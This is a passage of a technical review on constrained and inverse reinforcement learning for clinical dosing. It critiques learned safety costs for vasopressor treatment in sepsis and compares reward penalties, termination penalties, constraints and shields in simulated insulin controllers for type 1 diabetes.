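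In the hospital example, gradual dosing earns 8 and abrupt dosing earns 11. We can add a third option, no treatment, which earns 2. Without constraints, the predicted probability under the assumption is 95% for abrupt dosing and 5% for gradual dosing. If all 20 doctors in the records chose gradual dosing, this prediction is almost certainly wrong. Forbidding abrupt dosing raises the predicted probability of gradual dosing to 99.8% and the log-likelihood of the records by 61. Forbidding no treatment as well adds only 0.05, because its low return already makes it an unlikely choice. A method that accepts a constraint only when the gain exceeds, say, 1 would therefore forbid only abrupt dosing.

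This result depends on the scale of the reward. If developers divide all returns by 100, the model predicts that doctors are nearly indifferent between the options. Forbidding abrupt dosing then adds 8.5 to the log-likelihood, and forbidding the option of no treatment adds another 13.3, so the method forbids both. The smaller the assumed rewards, the closer the method comes to forbidding whatever doctors did not do, a weakness that a written cost limit does not have.

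For whole stays with continuous measurements, a neural network φ(s, a) replaces the list of forbidden options. Its output lies between 0 and 1 and estimates how permissible a step is. If r(τ) is the total reward of a stay τ, the model gives that stay the probability

P(τ) = exp(r(τ)) · Π φ(sₜ, aₜ) / Z

and training maximises the sum of log P(τ) over the recorded stays. Z is the sum of the same numerator over every possible stay, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training can raise P for the records by increasing φ for steps that doctors took, or by shrinking Z, which means reducing φ in stays that doctors did not produce. The exponential makes high-reward stays count most in Z, so φ falls mainly where treatment would have earned a lot and doctors still avoided it. The constraint cost of a step is 1 − φ.

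Summing over every possible hospital stay is infeasible, so the cost function is usually learned iteratively. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual procedure, which alternates between training a policy under the current cost function and updating that function. Each update raises the cost of steps that appear more often in the policy's stays than in the doctors'.

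This procedure conflicts somewhat with the aim of improving on doctors. If the cost explained the records perfectly, the policy's stays would match the doctors' and the policy would add nothing. Any improvement has to come from the randomness that the method assumes in doctors' choices. Doctors who choose with probability proportional to exp(return) sometimes pick the worse of two permitted doses, while a policy can always pick the better one. The method can therefore improve on doctors only if they choose well enough to reveal the limits but inconsistently enough to leave room for improvement within them.

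### Patient history and simulated violations

Earlier versions of the method usually judged each step from the current state alone and tested new policies in a simulator. The Constraint Transformer, introduced in the 2024 healthcare study, replaced both parts to suit hospital records.

The network uses causal attention, which weights each earlier item in a sequence by how much it matters to the current one and ignores later items. The cost of a dose can therefore depend on all earlier treatment. An attention model could in principle learn from the recorded sequence that a dose of 0.786 is more worrying after no drug than after a dose of 0.7, without the York study's added feature and formula. A further layer weights the steps of a stay so that a critical state counts for more than a routine one.

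The cost update also needs examples of treatment that breaks the unknown limits. Since nobody can endanger patients to collect these, the researchers trained a generative world model on the records and used it to simulate unsafe sequences of decisions. Training then contrasts these simulated stays with real ones in which doctors chose the treatment.

Simulated stays are good evidence of a constraint only under strict conditions, which Zhang, Chou and Chiu set out for robots in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026). The simulation starts from a state that the expert visited, follows a different sequence of actions for a few steps, and then continues in the best permitted way. If the total reward exceeds the expert's, the different sequence must have broken a constraint, because otherwise the expert could have earned more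 by following it. The proof assumes that the expert behaves optimally, that the reward is correct, and that the simulated response to every action matches the true one. Zhang, Chou and Chiu do not expect all these assumptions to hold exactly in practice.

On five simulated robot tasks, their policies spent between 34.6% and 96.8% less time violating constraints than those of an earlier offline method, which also learned from possibly unsafe behaviour. In a simpler test, where the constraint was a single boundary with a true value of −3.0, they estimated it as −2.98 for one robot but as −2.05 for another, whose demonstrations fitted the conditions for optimality less well. Decisions that doctors make at night with incomplete information are likely to fit those conditions even less well.

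The proof also shows only that a violation occurred somewhere in the sequence. Zhang, Chou and Chiu train the cost to be high on average over the whole sequence, and report that most of the states in their selected sequences broke the constraint. A sepsis stay may contain one abrupt change and 17 harmless steps, and the same training would raise the cost of all 18.

A world model may produce measurements that are smoother than a real patient's, or combinations of laboratory values that never occur in real patients. The cost network can then learn to tell simulated stays from real ones by these flaws rather than by hazardous treatment. Developers could check for this by simulating the doctors' own treatment with the same model. The cost network should assign these simulated stays about the same low cost as the original stays.

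### What the learned cost added

The Constraint Transformer study covers sepsis treatment and mechanical ventilation, but only the sepsis experiment is relevant to vasopressors. Its main baseline is DDPG, an unconstrained reinforcement-learning method that outputs continuous doses. CDT with the learned cost scored 8.85 percentage points higher than DDPG on ω, and CDT without any cost scored 7.75 points higher. The learned cost therefore accounts for about 1.1 points, or one eighth of the improvement, and the change in training method accounts for the rest.

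Even the larger gain is weak evidence of better treatment. ω relies on the link between agreement with the policy and survival, and confounding could explain that link, as it could in the AI Clinician study. The learned-cost policy also scored worst in its comparison on a doubly robust estimate, which combines weighted records with a fitted model.

The researchers also counted very high vasopressor doses and sudden changes of dose, and report that the learned cost made both less likely. This is the most direct test of whether a learned cost can capture the York hazard without anyone specifying it. However, the policy's highest vasopressor dose was only 0.11, so it could never change the dose by more than that, and it would have passed any test for large jumps even if it had learned nothing about them. If the figure is in the usual micrograms per kilogram per minute, it is less than a quarter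 of the dose at which the top level in the standard sepsis task begins. The sickest patients might then receive far too little.

The maximum recommended dose of 0.11 is also hard to reconcile with the reported error. The typical gap between the policy's vasopressor doses and the doctors' (the root-mean-square error) was 1.13, whereas a policy of giving no drug would have a gap of 0.32. If no recommendation exceeds 0.11, the gap can be at most 0.32 + 0.11 = 0.43. Unless the maximum and the error of 1.13 use different scales, at least one of them must be wrong. The count of sudden changes is hard to interpret until this conflict is resolved.

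The researchers argue that the learned cost has medical meaning because it is related to mean arterial pressure, which they treat as a hidden variable. But the patient's state already includes this pressure, so the network did not have to infer it. It would be more informative to compare pairs of recorded histories that differ only in the previous vasopressor dose, and check whether the learned cost of a high dose is higher when the previous dose was zero.

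### Why a treatment may be rare

Doctors may avoid a dose because it is dangerous, but a dose can be rare in the records for other reasons. It may have been unavailable when a patient needed it. For example, doctors usually give high-dose norepinephrine through a catheter in a large vein, so a patient without one may have to wait. The dose may also have been out of fashion, and a cost function learned from MIMIC-III would reproduce one hospital's old habits. Or staff may have given the dose often without recording it in the database, for example during an operation. In each case, if the assumed reward favours the missing treatment, the method can produce a cost function that wrongly penalises the treatment as unsafe.

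*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) shows this error. Two kinds of simulated traveller crossed a six-by-six grid. One preferred grass and the other rocks, and neither could enter water. From 20 journeys, the program correctly marked the water squares as forbidden, but it also forbade several dry squares only because no traveller had visited them.

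A learned cost can also miss hazards that appear in clinicians' records. Shah and colleagues consider a square as a possible constraint only if no expert entered it. Under that rule, a single recorded jump from no vasopressor to the top dose would be enough to rule out a constraint on such jumps, and some of the doctors' patients in the York study had one. A network with values between 0 and 1 can still treat the jump as mostly forbidden. But the more often doctors do something, the safer it looks, so a learned cost would probably accept leaving very low blood pressure almost untreated, a common choice in the AI Clinician study. A guideline-based cost can penalise common mistakes as well as rare ones.

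If a learned cost does little more than penalise rare treatment, the limit on unfamiliar treatment that Yan and colleagues used would do the same more transparently. Comparing the two on the same patients would show whether the learned cost justifies its added complexity. It does if it penalises fairly common hazards or allows rare treatments that intensive-care doctors consider safe.

### Limit, reward or consequence

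Better records would not show why doctors avoid a treatment. In the hospital example, doctors always choose gradual dosing, although abrupt dosing seems to earn 3 points more. They may be obeying a ban, the reward function may omit a harm worth 4 points, or the patient model may overestimate the benefit of abrupt dosing by 4 points. These explanations fit the records equally well but lead to different treatment for a patient in sudden shock, for whom abrupt dosing seems to earn 12 points more.

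| Explanation | Typical patient | Patient in shock |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors obey a ban | Gradual | Gradual |
| The reward omits a harm worth 4 points | Gradual, by 1 point | Abrupt, by 8 points |
| The patient model overestimates the benefit by 4 points | Gradual, by 1 point | Abrupt if the error is the same in shock, otherwise unknown |

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, has a similar ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that many different rewards can fit the same policy. Constraints add to the ambiguity. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that, under certain conditions, an unconstrained problem with a suitably reduced reward has the same solution as the constrained one. The reduced reward reproduces the expert's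 behaviour where the expert worked, but may fail under new conditions.

Developers may not need to infer a separate cost. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 conference paper, compares inferring a constraint with folding the same information into a corrected reward. The corrected reward is simpler to learn but generalises less well to new settings. For abrupt dosing, though, either approach could fail. A ban on abrupt dose changes, if carried over to patients in shock, would deny them a fast increase they need, whereas a corrected reward would allow it.

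Errors in the assumed reward pass into the learned cost, which sometimes helps. If the reward ignores heart-rhythm disturbances and doctors avoid abrupt treatment changes partly to prevent them, the learned cost makes up for the omission. In other cases, the error creates a new hazard. A survival reward gives no credit for comfort, so when doctors stop vasopressors for a dying patient, continuing the drug seems to earn a higher reward. An inverse method trained on such records may infer a rule against continuing it, and the resulting policy could then withhold vasopressors from equally ill patients who want full treatment. Excluding patients whose treatment was withdrawn would reduce this risk but, as in the AI Clinician study, could miss some of them.

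The argument for assuming that the reward is known comes mostly from robotics. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) argues that developers often know what a robot should maximise, such as speed in reaching a goal. Sepsis researchers have not agreed on a reward, and each reward they have used would make different treatments look like missed opportunities.

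*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the assumed model of human choice can produce large errors in the inferred reward. Under further assumptions, the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model. The result concerns rewards, but inferring costs relies on the same kind of model, so wrong assumptions about how doctors choose could also distort the inferred costs.

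Observing experts with different goals can narrow down the explanations. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) gives the example of drivers who take different routes but all keep their distance from other cars. Behaviour that they all avoid is more likely to reflect a shared rule than a personal preference, and the method does not need to know their rewards. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) also combines several tasks, and gives guarantees even when the expert's behaviour is not optimal. Shah and colleagues also sort unlabelled demonstrations into groups with different preferences while inferring the constraints that the groups share.

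Benac, Sharma and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, instead use experts' choices to correct the patient model. They assume that experts are nearly optimal and treat the gaps in their records as information about how patients respond to treatment. They tested the idea on low blood pressure in intensive care. In the hospital example, one would conclude that abrupt dosing works less well than the model predicts, the third explanation in the table. The gap in the records alone cannot show whether this conclusion or a ban is correct.

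Doctors who trained in the same system share habits as well as safety rules, so comparing doctors with different goals would not separate a harmless convention from a real hazard. Developers could instead show a panel of intensive-care doctors the histories and doses with the highest learned costs, and ask them directly which treatments they avoid as dangerous, which they could not give at the time and which they had never considered.

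## Low blood sugar as penalty or constraint in insulin dosing

People with type 1 diabetes cannot make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they take it as a drug. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the body over years, while too much can cause low blood sugar within hours, which can lead to coma or death if severe. An artificial pancreas automates much of the dosing. A sensor reports glucose about every five minutes, a program chooses a dose, and a pump delivers it.

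The sensor measures glucose, and clinicians broadly agree on which values are dangerous, so developers do not have to infer this hazard from doctors' habits. They can also test policies on simulated patients and count violations directly, which they cannot do with hospital records. The standard simulator, UVA/Padova, models how food, the liver and insulin change a person's glucose. According to *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, the US Food and Drug Administration has approved the simulator, which contains 300 virtual patients who differ in traits such as insulin sensitivity and how fast the stomach empties. Many studies use an open-source version with 30 of these patients.

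### A reward that punishes lows more steeply

Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, put the whole hazard in the reward. At each five-minute step, their controller receives minus the risk of the current glucose level b, in mg/dL:

risk(b) = 10 · [3.5506 · (ln(b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

The formula printed in the paper has a misplaced bracket and a slightly different first constant, and gives a risk of about 553 at 70 mg/dL. The version above gives 25 at both 70 and 280, as Fox and colleagues intended. ln(b)^0.8353 is 3.348 at 70 and 4.238 at 280, each 0.445 away from 3.7932. Multiplying that difference by 3.5506, squaring the result and multiplying by ten gives 25. The risk is zero at about 139, so a reading 69 mg/dL below that point carries the same risk as one 141 above it.

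*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) bases its reward on another common risk function, the Kovatchev index, which has the constants 1.509, 1.084 and 5.381 in place of the three above. The two functions weigh lows against highs quite differently:

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Risk in Fox and colleagues | Kovatchev risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.3 | 22.5 |
| 70 | 25.0 | 7.8 |
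| 180 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| 250 | 17.6 | 22.4 |

Under the Kovatchev index, a step at a glucose level of 50 receives the same penalty as a step at 250. Under the other function, the penalty at 50 is 3.2 times the penalty at 250, so a controller trained on it should tolerate more high glucose to avoid lows. The shape of each curve sets the trade-off between lows and highs, as a penalty weight λ would, though neither formula contains one.

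### When ending the episode pays

The simulated run stops if glucose falls below 10 or rises above 1,000. Because every reward is zero or negative, stopping early can improve the total. Suppose an untrained controller leaves glucose at 400, where the risk is about 56 per step. With γ = 0.99, the total reward is about −5,600. A massive overdose might bring glucose below 10 in two hours, at an average risk of 80 per step. No penalties follow the end of the run, so killing the virtual patient gives a total of about −1,700, which is better than the total for leaving glucose high.

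Fox and colleagues countered this by subtracting 100,000 points whenever a run ended at a dangerous glucose level. Discounted over two hours, the penalty lowers the overdose's total to about −80,000. It is also large enough in every other case, because the risk within the cut-offs is at most about 402 per step. Even an endless run at the worst level therefore loses a discounted total of about 40,200 points, less than ending the run would. With γ = 0.999, that total would be ten times as large, and a penalty of 100,000 might not be enough.

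Another remedy is to make the reward positive. When Fox and colleagues adapted trained controllers to new virtual patients, they dropped the termination penalty and added 100 points to the reward at every step. A dangerous glucose level ends the run, so a controller that causes one loses the points it would have earned later. If runs never ended early, the added points would not change which policy is best, because every policy would gain the same amount.

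On six virtual patients, the termination penalty reduced catastrophic failures from 4.2% to 0.2% of ten-day test runs. A catastrophic failure meant glucose below 5 mg/dL, but the virtual patients, unlike real people, could not eat sugar to correct a low. The penalty was not enough by itself. Across all 30 patients, almost half the test runs failed when Fox and colleagues used the final network from training, and nearly a fifth failed when they used the network with the lowest risk in validation. The rate fell to 0.07% when they first rejected every network that had let glucose drop below 30 mg/dL in validation. This rejection rule is a hard constraint, applied when choosing a policy instead of during training.

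Under the selected controllers, blood sugar was below 70 mg/dL for a median of 0.73% of the time, compared with 1.98% under a PID controller, the type used in many commercial pumps. It was above 180 mg/dL slightly more often (26.2% against 24.7%), a trade-off that the risk function encourages.

Termination penalties can also be badly placed. *An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) subtracts 100 points and ends the run when glucose falls below 70 or exceeds 200. A reading of 201 after a meal therefore incurs the same penalty as a reading of 69. Because the run stops at the first low, the controller also cannot learn that 40 is worse than 69.

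*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* applies its large penalty at a much lower glucose level, subtracting 15,000 points when predicted glucose is 39 or less. A 1% chance of that penalty lowers the expected reward by 150 points, about as much as seven steps at a glucose of 250. The penalty therefore favours holding back insulin well before glucose reaches 39, and its size determines how much high glucose the controller allows to reduce that risk.

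### A limit taken from clinical targets

A constrained design can reward time in range, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180, and charge a separate cost for time below 70. Diabetes care already has targets for both. The usual reference is an international consensus from 2019, whose commonly quoted targets for most adults are less than 4% of the time below 70 and less than 1% below 54. That is about 58 and 14 minutes a day. As constraints, they become:

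maximise E[share of time from 70 to 180]
subject to E[share of time below 70] ≤ 0.04 and E[share of time below 54] ≤ 0.01

The second limit is necessary because the first counts a reading of 69 mg/dL the same as one of 40 mg/dL. Both limits apply to one person's glucose, so developers should check them for each patient and not only on average across patients.

The limits should also apply to undiscounted time. With five-minute steps and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a low sixteen hours into a run counts only 15% as much as one at the start.

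Time in range is a poor training signal for high glucose because it gives 190 and 400 mg/dL the same score. *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023) found that such a reward sometimes left the controller unable to bring glucose down after meals. Developers can avoid this by using a reward that falls steadily as glucose rises above the target range, while keeping the limits on low glucose.

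In *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the "cost" is the main objective, which the policy minimises, and not a constraint cost.

### Limits that training did not meet

In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Type 1 Diabetes*, Baldisseri, Lops and colleagues (2026) trained an insulin controller with a Lagrange multiplier for each of three costs. The first two limit glucose more strictly than the consensus targets do, allowing it to be below 90 for at most 5% of the time and above 140 for at most 20%. The third cost is the amount by which insulin on board (insulin already given that is still active) exceeds 6 units by day or 3 units at night.

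They compared this controller with an unconstrained method called TD3 and with the Yale protocol, a set of rules for intravenous insulin. A fourth controller applies a condition at every step. If G is the current glucose and G′ the next value, the condition at the lower end is

G′ − 90 ≥ (1 − η) · (G − 90)

With η = 0.1, for example, glucose may fall by at most 4 mg/dL in one step from 130, but by only 1 from 100. The condition allows smaller falls as glucose approaches 90. Training uses penalties and a simple model of the patient to encourage the controller to meet this condition, but the controller can still violate it.

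The main results come from three simulated days with one virtual adult:

| Controller | Time from 70 to 180 | Below 70 | Below 90 | Above 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale protocol | 74.5% | 1.1% | 3.7% | 57.4% |
| TD3, no constraints | 88.9% | 6.4% | 18.3% | 37.9% |
| Lagrange multipliers | 89.2% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 45.0% |
| Condition at every step | 89.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 45.2% |

Both constrained controllers eliminated time below 70 without reducing time in range. But the multiplier version met only one of its two glucose limits, because glucose was above 140 for 45% of the time and the limit was 20%. Together, the two limits require glucose to be between 90 and 140 at least 75% of the time, and the best of the four controllers achieved 55%. If no controller can do better with this patient's meals, the problem has no feasible solution, and the multipliers keep rising until they reach their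 ceiling. The balance between highs and lows then depends on that ceiling instead of the limits.

The version with multipliers also failed to meet the lower limit when Baldisseri and colleagues tested all ten virtual adults. Glucose was below 90 for an average of 7.5% of the time, above the limit of 5%. The average was 15.6% with TD3 and 3.6% with the step-by-step condition. Since time below 70 can't exceed time below 90, the step-by-step condition also met the consensus target of 4% for time below 70, on average. The 7.5% figure doesn't show whether the multiplier version met that target.

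Discounting may be part of the problem. The simulation uses one-minute steps with γ = 0.99, so a low three hours after a dose counts only 16% as much as an immediate one. Fox and colleagues used the same γ with five-minute steps, so the same low counts 70% as much. Because insulin acts over hours, the shorter steps discount much of the harm that a dose causes. A higher multiplier can compensate on average, but it also gives too much weight to lows that come too soon for the next dose to prevent.

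These results do not isolate the effect of using a constraint instead of a penalty, because the reward used with the multipliers already subtracts points when blood sugar is below 90, and many more when it is below 70. If TD3 used the same reward, the comparison shows the effect of adding the limits to a penalty, but Baldisseri and colleagues do not say which reward TD3 used.

### A reward penalty with a filter

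*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines a reward penalty with a filter. The controller predicts the short-term risk of each possible dose and subtracts a multiple of that risk from the reward during training. When choosing a dose, it rejects any whose predicted risk exceeds 0.25. If every dose exceeds that threshold, it chooses the one with the lowest risk.

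They tested it for 14 days on ten virtual patients in each age group. In the table, PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method without constraints, and Safe-PPO is an earlier glucose controller with added safety measures.

| Controller | Adults, 70 to 180 | Adults, below 70 | Adolescents, 70 to 180 | Adolescents, below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 80.4% | 9.7% | 66.6% | 20.3% |
| PPO | 77.3% | 2.2% | 65.7% | 13.8% |
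| Safe-PPO | 76.0% | 1.9% | 66.3% | 13.3% |
| Penalty and filter | 82.0% | 4.2% | 71.6% | 11.2% |

In adults, the new controller had the most time in range but nearly twice as much time below 70 as PPO. A 4% limit on time below 70 would accept PPO and narrowly reject the new controller, which had 4.2%. Patients varied so much that this 0.2-point excess is little reason to reject it. Compared with PPO, the new controller gains 4.7 percentage points of time in range for 2.0 extra points below 70, so a fixed penalty would favour PPO only if it subtracted more than 2.35 points of time in range for each point below 70.

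No controller in the study would meet the 4% limit for adolescents. The lowest figure was 10.0%, from a slower planning method that kept glucose in range only 57% of the time. Developers would need to find out whether any controller could meet the limit for these patients before deciding to relax it.

Raising the filter's threshold above 0.25 substantially increased time below 70. The safety cost did not fall steadily as the penalty weight rose, because the filter still determined which actions were available. A penalty weight tuned with a filter in place may therefore be wrong if the filter is removed.

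### Sudden changes in insulin

None of these training methods puts a cost limit on changes in the insulin dose, and copying the York penalty on abrupt vasopressor changes would be a mistake. A person about to eat may need a large dose at once, after hours of very little insulin. Spreading that dose out would leave glucose high after the meal and could leave insulin active after the food has been absorbed.

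Insulin on board is a better measure of the hazard, because the danger often comes from several doses whose effects overlap. Three moderate doses in an hour might never trigger a penalty on sudden changes, yet together cause a severe low. Baldisseri and colleagues addressed this directly by capping insulin on board. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) takes a simpler approach, limiting each dose to 3 units and requiring a short wait before the next.

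*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* subtracts 0.001 times the square of the insulin dose from the reward. A dose of 10 units lowers the reward by 0.1 and a dose of 20 units lowers it by 0.4. This discourages large doses but does not penalise change as such, because the penalty is the same whether a dose is new or repeated. Lops, Ramdan and colleagues use supervisory rules outside the trained policy to suspend insulin when glucose is below 90 mg/dL and to apply a "rate limit" of 0.03 units per minute. That limit could refer to the infusion rate itself or to how fast it changes.

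Developers can also make hazardous doses harder to choose. Fox and colleagues mapped half the network's possible outputs to no insulin and capped each five-minute dose at roughly the patient's normal meal dose. When they removed the zero-insulin half for one virtual child, catastrophic failures rose from 0% to 6.6%.

### From virtual patients to real ones

A controller that meets its limits on the patient used for training can break them on other patients. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight constrained algorithms on one virtual patient from each group and tested them on nine others. The groups covered children, adolescents and adults, with type 1 or type 2 diabetes. On their training patients, seven algorithms met the study's requirements of more than 80% time in range and a Kovatchev risk below 5,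 but none of them met either requirement on new patients. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. Constrained policy optimisation, for example, went from 87% to 77%. The eighth algorithm performed badly even on its training patients.

Training on a single patient makes this a severe test, and a wider mix of patients would probably reduce the drop. Kwon and colleagues instead added a shield, which predicts glucose after each candidate dose and makes a dose less likely if the prediction falls below 80 mg/dL, leaving a 10 mg/dL margin above 70 for prediction error. In type 1 diabetes, the shield raised time in range by 3 to 8 points for six of the eight algorithms. However, the shield switches off these predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors there caused repeated corrections, so the original policy is in control when a low is closest.

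Adapting a controller to each person would need a great deal of data. Fox and colleagues trained each controller on 6,000 simulated days (more than 16 years), and adapting an existing one to a new patient took 1,000 days (nearly three years). Most of the learning would therefore have to happen in a simulator, where glucose may be easier to control than in real life. In their tests, an idealised version of careful human dosing kept glucose in range for a median of 71% of the time, while a study they cite found an average of 52% in real people. The idealised version never forgets a dose or miscounts carbohydrates, which could explain much of the gap. A controller's 73% in the simulator is therefore no evidence that it would beat real people by 20 points. Kwon and colleagues also warn that unannounced meals and acute stress could invalidate their shield's predictions.

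Reinforcement learning for insulin dosing has been tested in patients. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) cites a proof-of-concept trial of personalised dosing for high-fat meals and aerobic exercise in type 1 diabetes. A trial can measure average time with glucose below 70 mg/dL fairly quickly because the sensor records it continuously, but rare catastrophic failures are much harder to detect. When Fox and colleagues tested their adapted controllers in 9,000 ten-day simulated runs, 20 ended in catastrophic failure. None of those failures occurred in the first 450 runs, which covered more than 12 years of simulated time. At the overall failure rate, 450 runs would have about a 37% chance of containing no failures. A trial of 50 people using the controller for 90 days would provide the same amount of data.
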